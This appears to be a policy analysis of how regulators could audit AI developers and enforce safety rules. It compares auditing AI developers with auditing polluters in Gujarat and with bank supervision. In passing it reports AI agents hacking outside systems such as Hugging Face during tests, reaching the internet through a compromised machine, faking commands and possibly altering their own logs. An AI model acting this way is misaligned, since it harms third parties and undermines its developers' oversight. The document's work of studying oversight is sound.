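If one record in a thousand shows a problem and the regulator reads a thousand records at random, the chance that she finds no problem is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

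| Records showing a problem | Chance of missing all of them in 100 records | In 1,000 records | In 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 74% |

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every problem she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the 37 percent chance of missing everything rises to 61 percent.

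Random sampling can therefore estimate how frequent common problems are, but it often misses rare ones. If each of the three break-ins among Anthropic's 141,006 test runs appeared in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 98 percent chance of missing all three. A regulator would have had to read about 89,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

A regulator is much more likely to find a problem if she knows where to look. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 runs show a problem, and all 100 are among its 5,000 hacking tests. One hacking test in 50 then shows the problem, so if she read 150 of them at random, she would miss it only 5 percent of the time.

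The formula fails if the company chooses which records the regulator sees. Suppose the same company hands over 20,000 runs it considers relevant, and these include only two of the 100 bad ones. A regulator who samples 1,000 of them may think she has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, but the true figure is about 90 percent. If the company has left out all 100, she will find nothing even if she reads all 20,000.

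A company can select misleading evidence without meaning to. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the matching transcript for only three of them. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages. It concluded that the transcripts contained only about 30 percent of the activity.

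OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the team could identify the writers of 99 out of 100 messages. It also discovered the faked commands on this visit. The true figure could still be about 95 percent, and the result doesn't cover agents that never used the board.

The test worked because the message board was a separate list that the team could check the transcripts against. A regulator could create such a list by requiring a company to number every test run before it starts. The regulator could then choose which runs to inspect, and the company would have to explain any it could not produce.

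### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Regulators often leave the checking to private auditors whom the company hires. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that this system can work badly and that it can be much improved. Since 1996 the state has required its dirtier industrial plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so auditors were probably inventing some of the figures.

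Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 plants in two regions that required such an audit. They randomly chose half of the plants for it and left the rest with the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
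- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because they seemed more believable there. Under the new system, false reports fell by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of audits. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's false reports were not simply the result of it attracting dishonest people.

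The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut the most. Duflo and colleagues think the plants made these cuts because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

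The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some evidence that the accuracy payments helped, but it didn't come from random assignment. They caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

### From smokestacks to AI models

The conflict of interest is the clearest parallel with AI, since a developer that can choose its evaluator can avoid a strict one. The Gujarat case also shows that rotating auditors and threatening to revoke their licences may achieve little if nobody checks their work.

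Repeat checks are harder to do on AI models than on factory chimneys. Gujarat's inspectors could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. A dangerous ability in an AI model has no agreed unit or limit, and two competent teams may get different results because they prompt the model differently. To repeat the first team's test, the second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the original transcripts.

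Checking a fifth of the work would also deter AI evaluators less than it deterred auditors in Gujarat. An auditor who falsified ten readings, each with a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, had an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked. An AI evaluator who misreported two assessments in a year would face only a 36 percent chance, so a regulator would need to check nearly every assessment.

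Random assignment also works less well when there are only a few qualified evaluators, because each could expect to work with the same company again. It would still prevent the company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome report. Central payment matters less for METR, which already refuses fees for such assessments. METR depends on companies for access, so a legal right to that access would do more for its independence than a public salary.

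### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this. They have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an outside evaluator and so has an interest in the argument, but the facts support it, since the main model in the attack was never meant for release.

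Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It also says it aims to let evaluators understand its systems as well as it does, but outsiders will be able to judge the access only when METR reports what it could and could not see.

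OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Their access is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

METR will study misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow their developers' intentions. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone could tell. METR and Redwood had three people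 there for six days.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

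The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from gossip but makes employees less useful as sources. If an engineer mentions an incident that nobody recorded, Apollo may be unable to report it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also have made employees more cautious with outsiders.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises OpenAI, praises its choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's wording supports his argument, since an employee with access to "some" resources for one project has less freedom than a colleague who can look around. He also thinks Goodfire's work resembles ordinary contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly declined. An evaluator that might later sell to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

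OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, in which companies promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still unclear in October how evaluators should be funded, how much access they would get and whom they would report to.

### Audits with the force of law

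Ziosi describes California's approach to frontier AI as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The state is better equipped for disclosure than for verification, and the Carnegie Endowment report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified companies some protection in lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and letting people report misconduct by an auditor. Gujarat had licensed auditors too, so enrolment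 would probably not be enough unless somebody also repeated the AI auditors' work.

Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the state will rely on the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself or by paying a second team to repeat part of each audit.

The European Union has the strongest power on paper. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks the same fines as for breaking other rules on general-purpose models.

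Even the Article 92 power might not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because the Act excludes research models and OpenAI had deactivated the model within weeks. Article 92 also doesn't cover access to the company's test logs, so the AI Office would have to use its separate power to demand information to get them.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who gets the findings |
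|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, by agreement | No fee; OpenAI supplied computing credits | Records that OpenAI provided for an agreed period | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | No fee, under METR's usual policy | "Employee-like" access | The public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, data, monitoring records and staff | The public, after redactions |
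| AI Office under Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The model, including source code | The Commission |
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The plant and its emissions | The regulator and the plant |

The embedded evaluators may learn far more than the AI Office would from a model alone. Apollo's staff, for example, will be able to examine training records that the AI Office might never think to request. But a regulator that relies on the evaluators' public reports sees the findings only after the company has had a chance to ask for cuts. A law could give the regulator the advantages of both approaches by letting it appoint the embedded team and receive the full report, with redactions only in the public version.

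### Records held by others

Some evidence about an AI company is outside its control. METR and Redwood used Hugging Face's report to check the dates OpenAI had given them. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end of the period under review because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on the same date, and the transcripts were consistent with this. The date is probably right, because Hugging Face had no reason to help OpenAI understate how long the attacks lasted.

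Firms that an AI agent has attacked can usually show when it entered, which files it opened and which accounts it used. They may have evidence the developer lacks, especially if the agent has altered its own logs. But they can miss an intrusion, as two of Anthropic's victims did.

Agents can also leave traces with companies other than the developer and the target. In the July attack, they reached the internet partly through a computer that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. The customer had been hacked, but Modal's systems had not. Records from such a machine could show what passed through it, if someone requests them before they are routinely deleted.

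Companies that rent computing power to AI developers can confirm how much the developers used. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly a month on 100,000 chips. A cloud provider's bills would show whether a developer had rented that much, but not whether it had trained one large model or several smaller ones, or had used the chips to serve customers. A developer with its own data centres would have no such bills, although its electricity supplier's records would give a rougher indication of its computing use.

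Testing contractors know more about the models. They can show which version a developer sent them, when they tested it and what they reported back. A regulator could compare this with the developer's published account to see whether the developer left out a bad result. Contractors cannot confirm that they received the version staff use internally, and they may share the developer's blind spots, as Irregular did in Anthropic's tests. They also risk losing a client, so a regulator would do better to demand their original logs than to ask for their opinion.

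None of these outsiders can show what the developer's staff understood at the time. Hugging Face's logs can date the break-in, but they contain nothing about the alert OpenAI received on 27 June or why its staff let the test continue. To find that out, a regulator would need OpenAI's internal messages from that day or testimony from the staff who were on call.

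## Would regulators of AI companies hold back as bank supervisors have?

A regulator who has confirmed a danger at an AI company still has to decide whether to act. Bank supervisors often waited because they feared blame, lacked staff or money, worried about the local economy or could not agree with another agency. Regulators of AI companies have some of the same reasons to wait, but so far a lack of legal power and time explains more of their record.

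### Few firms and a lot of money

A bank supervisor in a crisis may have too few people to close hundreds of failing banks, but there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to investigate each one. However, several developers had the same problem at once, since Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked real systems. If regulators accepted OpenAI's objection that California had singled it out, they would have to act against most of the industry or nobody. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

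California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI even though the state could lose a lot by driving developers away. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Los Angeles Times reports that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. State bank examiners were more lenient when their local economy was weak, so California might still protect its main source of growth. One lawsuit doesn't rule this out, because the state could settle for less than it would demand from a less valuable company.

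The federal government also has a reason to hold back because it wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. A case from the chip industry shows how this might work. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. Commerce imposed trade restrictions on Megaspeed only in November 2026. The sequence looks suspicious, but the Justice Department would prosecute smuggling anyway, and Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

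Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, within about a week of launching it. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) calls this a "federal suspension". If federal officials demanded it, they acted far faster than bank supervisors usually do.

### Experts, job moves and divided authority

Regulators depend on AI companies for technical knowledge. Ziosi notes that California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices partly because they hold much of the relevant expertise. In late 2025 Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). By comparison, JPMorgan alone had about 65 federal examiners, who still missed its losses. A small team is more likely to overlook a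 danger than to tolerate one it understands, although officials who need a company's help may also hesitate to antagonise it.

People also move between AI companies and the bodies that shape policy on them. Since contributing to the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they aren't evidence that anyone softened advice to please a future employer, and research on bank examiners found no support for that theory. To guard against this, a regulator could make officials wait before joining a company they have supervised, but that might put off the experts it most needs.

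Divided authority caused delay at banks because state examiners partly reversed their federal colleagues' downgrades. No American state can reverse another state's lawsuit, so if one attorney general holds back, others can still act. Divided authority does more harm when the body that receives information lacks the power to use it. The Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, and Bonta had to subpoena OpenAI for the facts. Congress could remove the states' powers by passing a weaker federal law. However, a rewritten version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill, would override only state laws that are less strict, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues.

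### A pause is not a bank closure

The best argument for leaving a weak bank open is that closing it could start a panic. AI developers have no insured deposits, and their customers cannot start a run by withdrawing money. A regulator can also stop one dangerous activity without closing the company. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself paused some work on its Astra model in August until it had stronger security. The company survived, though it complained of "great cost and delays" from its new safeguards.

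Pausing still hurts a company if its rivals carry on, and a long pause could frighten investors who expect rapid growth. A regulator could reduce the competitive harm by applying the same temporary limit to every developer with the same weakness.

In other ways, the absence of deposits makes regulators more likely to delay. When a bank fails, the deposit insurer pays, so at least one public body loses money by waiting. No agency has to pay from its own budget when an AI model breaks into someone else's servers. The victim bears much of the cost, and the developer may bear little unless somebody sues.

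At first, fear of blame should hold back AI regulators less than it has bank supervisors. Most authorities have never certified an AI developer as safe, so acting against one would not expose an earlier mistake. That could change if governments start approving models before release, because an official who later stopped an approved model would have to explain why it was approved.

### The missing trigger

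AI regulators have no number like the capital ratio that obliges a bank supervisor to act. Developers mostly write their own danger thresholds, decide when a model has crossed one, and choose what to do about it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the rules they have written.

OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed how hard such rules are to enforce. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company's safety framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have added them before release, which would break SB 53.

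OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" but said the Midas Project had misread it. In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune, OpenAI said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if its high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The distinction is sensible because a model that can act alone for hours has more opportunity to do harm unnoticed. But OpenAI clarified the rule in the report on a model to which the rule might have applied. A bank supervisor would be harder to persuade if a bank redefined capital in the week its capital ratio fell too low.

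Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, no official finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known.

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework under which it would give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The group found no risk levels in the published documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to the Romanian article *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* in Capital.

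OpenAI replied that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer one explained how its practices met regulators' requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated. OpenAI may have assigned the levels without publishing them. A regulator could settle much of this dispute by asking for the four levels and the dates staff assigned them.

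OpenAI's nonprofit parent could also act as a check on the company, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees warning signs that the nonprofit may not be providing the independent oversight that OpenAI's restructuring agreements were meant to ensure.

Congress could give officials the legal power to stop dangerous AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Neither is law. Both would leave the decision to a political appointee, who could no longer claim to lack the power to act but would still be tempted to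 wait.

A numerical trigger would limit that discretion, but a badly chosen one could reward companies for not looking for problems. Suppose a law required a developer to stop certain tests once it had found ten unauthorised intrusions in a year. A company that searched its records thoroughly might find 30 and have to stop, while a careless rival with 100 intrusions might find five and carry on. A safer trigger would depend partly on facts that outsiders can confirm, such as a victim's report of a break-in, and would require a thorough search of the test records afterwards.

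### What governments have done so far

Most official action in the United States relies on general consumer-protection law, not on laws written for AI.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida attorney general | Sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, fraud, public nuisance and other claims |
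| 4 August | Coalition of state attorneys general | Asked OpenAI to stop the tests behind the Hugging Face attack | None needed for a request |
| September | California attorney general | Announced a formal investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena on 30 September | Investigative powers |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Unfair or deceptive practices |
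| Autumn | Federal Trade Commission | Sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | The same |
| Autumn | Eight state attorneys general | Sued OpenAI | Consumer protection |
| 16 November | California attorney general | Sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |

Florida's suit against OpenAI mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT users, including children, but it also alleges concealment. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation.

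The August request shows the limits of the states' power, because OpenAI was free to refuse it. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, and to protect employees who reported harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry had been under way for months before it became public, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The commission subpoenaed marketing material as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing material matters because a company can break consumer law by exaggerating its safety even if no law required the safeguards.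 By October the commission had not said whether it had found a violation.

According to California Attorney General Bonta, the state's complaint similarly alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments but broke its own internal policies. If each of the 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that no court has ruled on the claims.

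Legislators can also use a Senate inquiry or a hearing in Australia's parliament to make executives answer questions in public, but not to fine a company for running an unsafe test. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission has been able to fine AI developers under the AI Act since August, but no fine is publicly known.

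Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI 71 days after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and sued after 118 days. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took nine months to downgrade the bank after finding its liquidity problems. However, a lawsuit doesn't bind a company until a court grants an order, so the lag before binding action in the OpenAI case has not ended.

This record shows little forbearance over the Hugging Face attack. Authorities began asking questions within weeks, but American agencies had no explicit power to order safer testing, and the courts have had little time to act. The response to OpenAI's alleged breaches of its frameworks looks more like forbearance, because SB 53 already lets the attorney general seek penalties and much of the evidence is public. But his office may be investigating confidentially or may have concluded that OpenAI's reading was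 reasonable. The case for calling its inaction forbearance will be much stronger if the office obtains the internal risk assessments and then neither acts nor explains why.

### The case for patience

Regulators can do harm by acting too soon on a technology that changes quickly. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. A rule that required a particular kind of test could become useless within a year and still cost companies money.

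Strict rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that the monitoring OpenAI wants California to require would burden smaller developers most. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025 while lobbying against SB 53. Kimura added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

Enforcement could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI searched its records and gave California a total, which the state then used in its lawsuit. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer not to search their companies' records.

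These arguments are strong reasons to delay permanent, detailed rules, but much weaker reasons to delay an investigation, an order to preserve records or a short pause in one kind of test, because officials can easily reverse those measures. Investigations also produce the evidence that a patient regulator is waiting for. Waiting is also risky if developers train more capable models with the same weak controls in the meantime.

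Regulators can encourage companies to report their own incidents by fining them much less for those they report. Suppose a company thinks the state has a 20 percent chance of discovering an unreported incident. If the fine is $1 million either way, reporting costs $1 million and silence costs $200,000 on average. Under SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the fine for a reported incident would have to be below $200,000 to make reporting cheaper. A higher maximum for concealment would let the state fine serious misconduct more heavily while keeping reporting cheaper than silence. The company must also have a duty to search its records, or it could avoid both fines by never looking.
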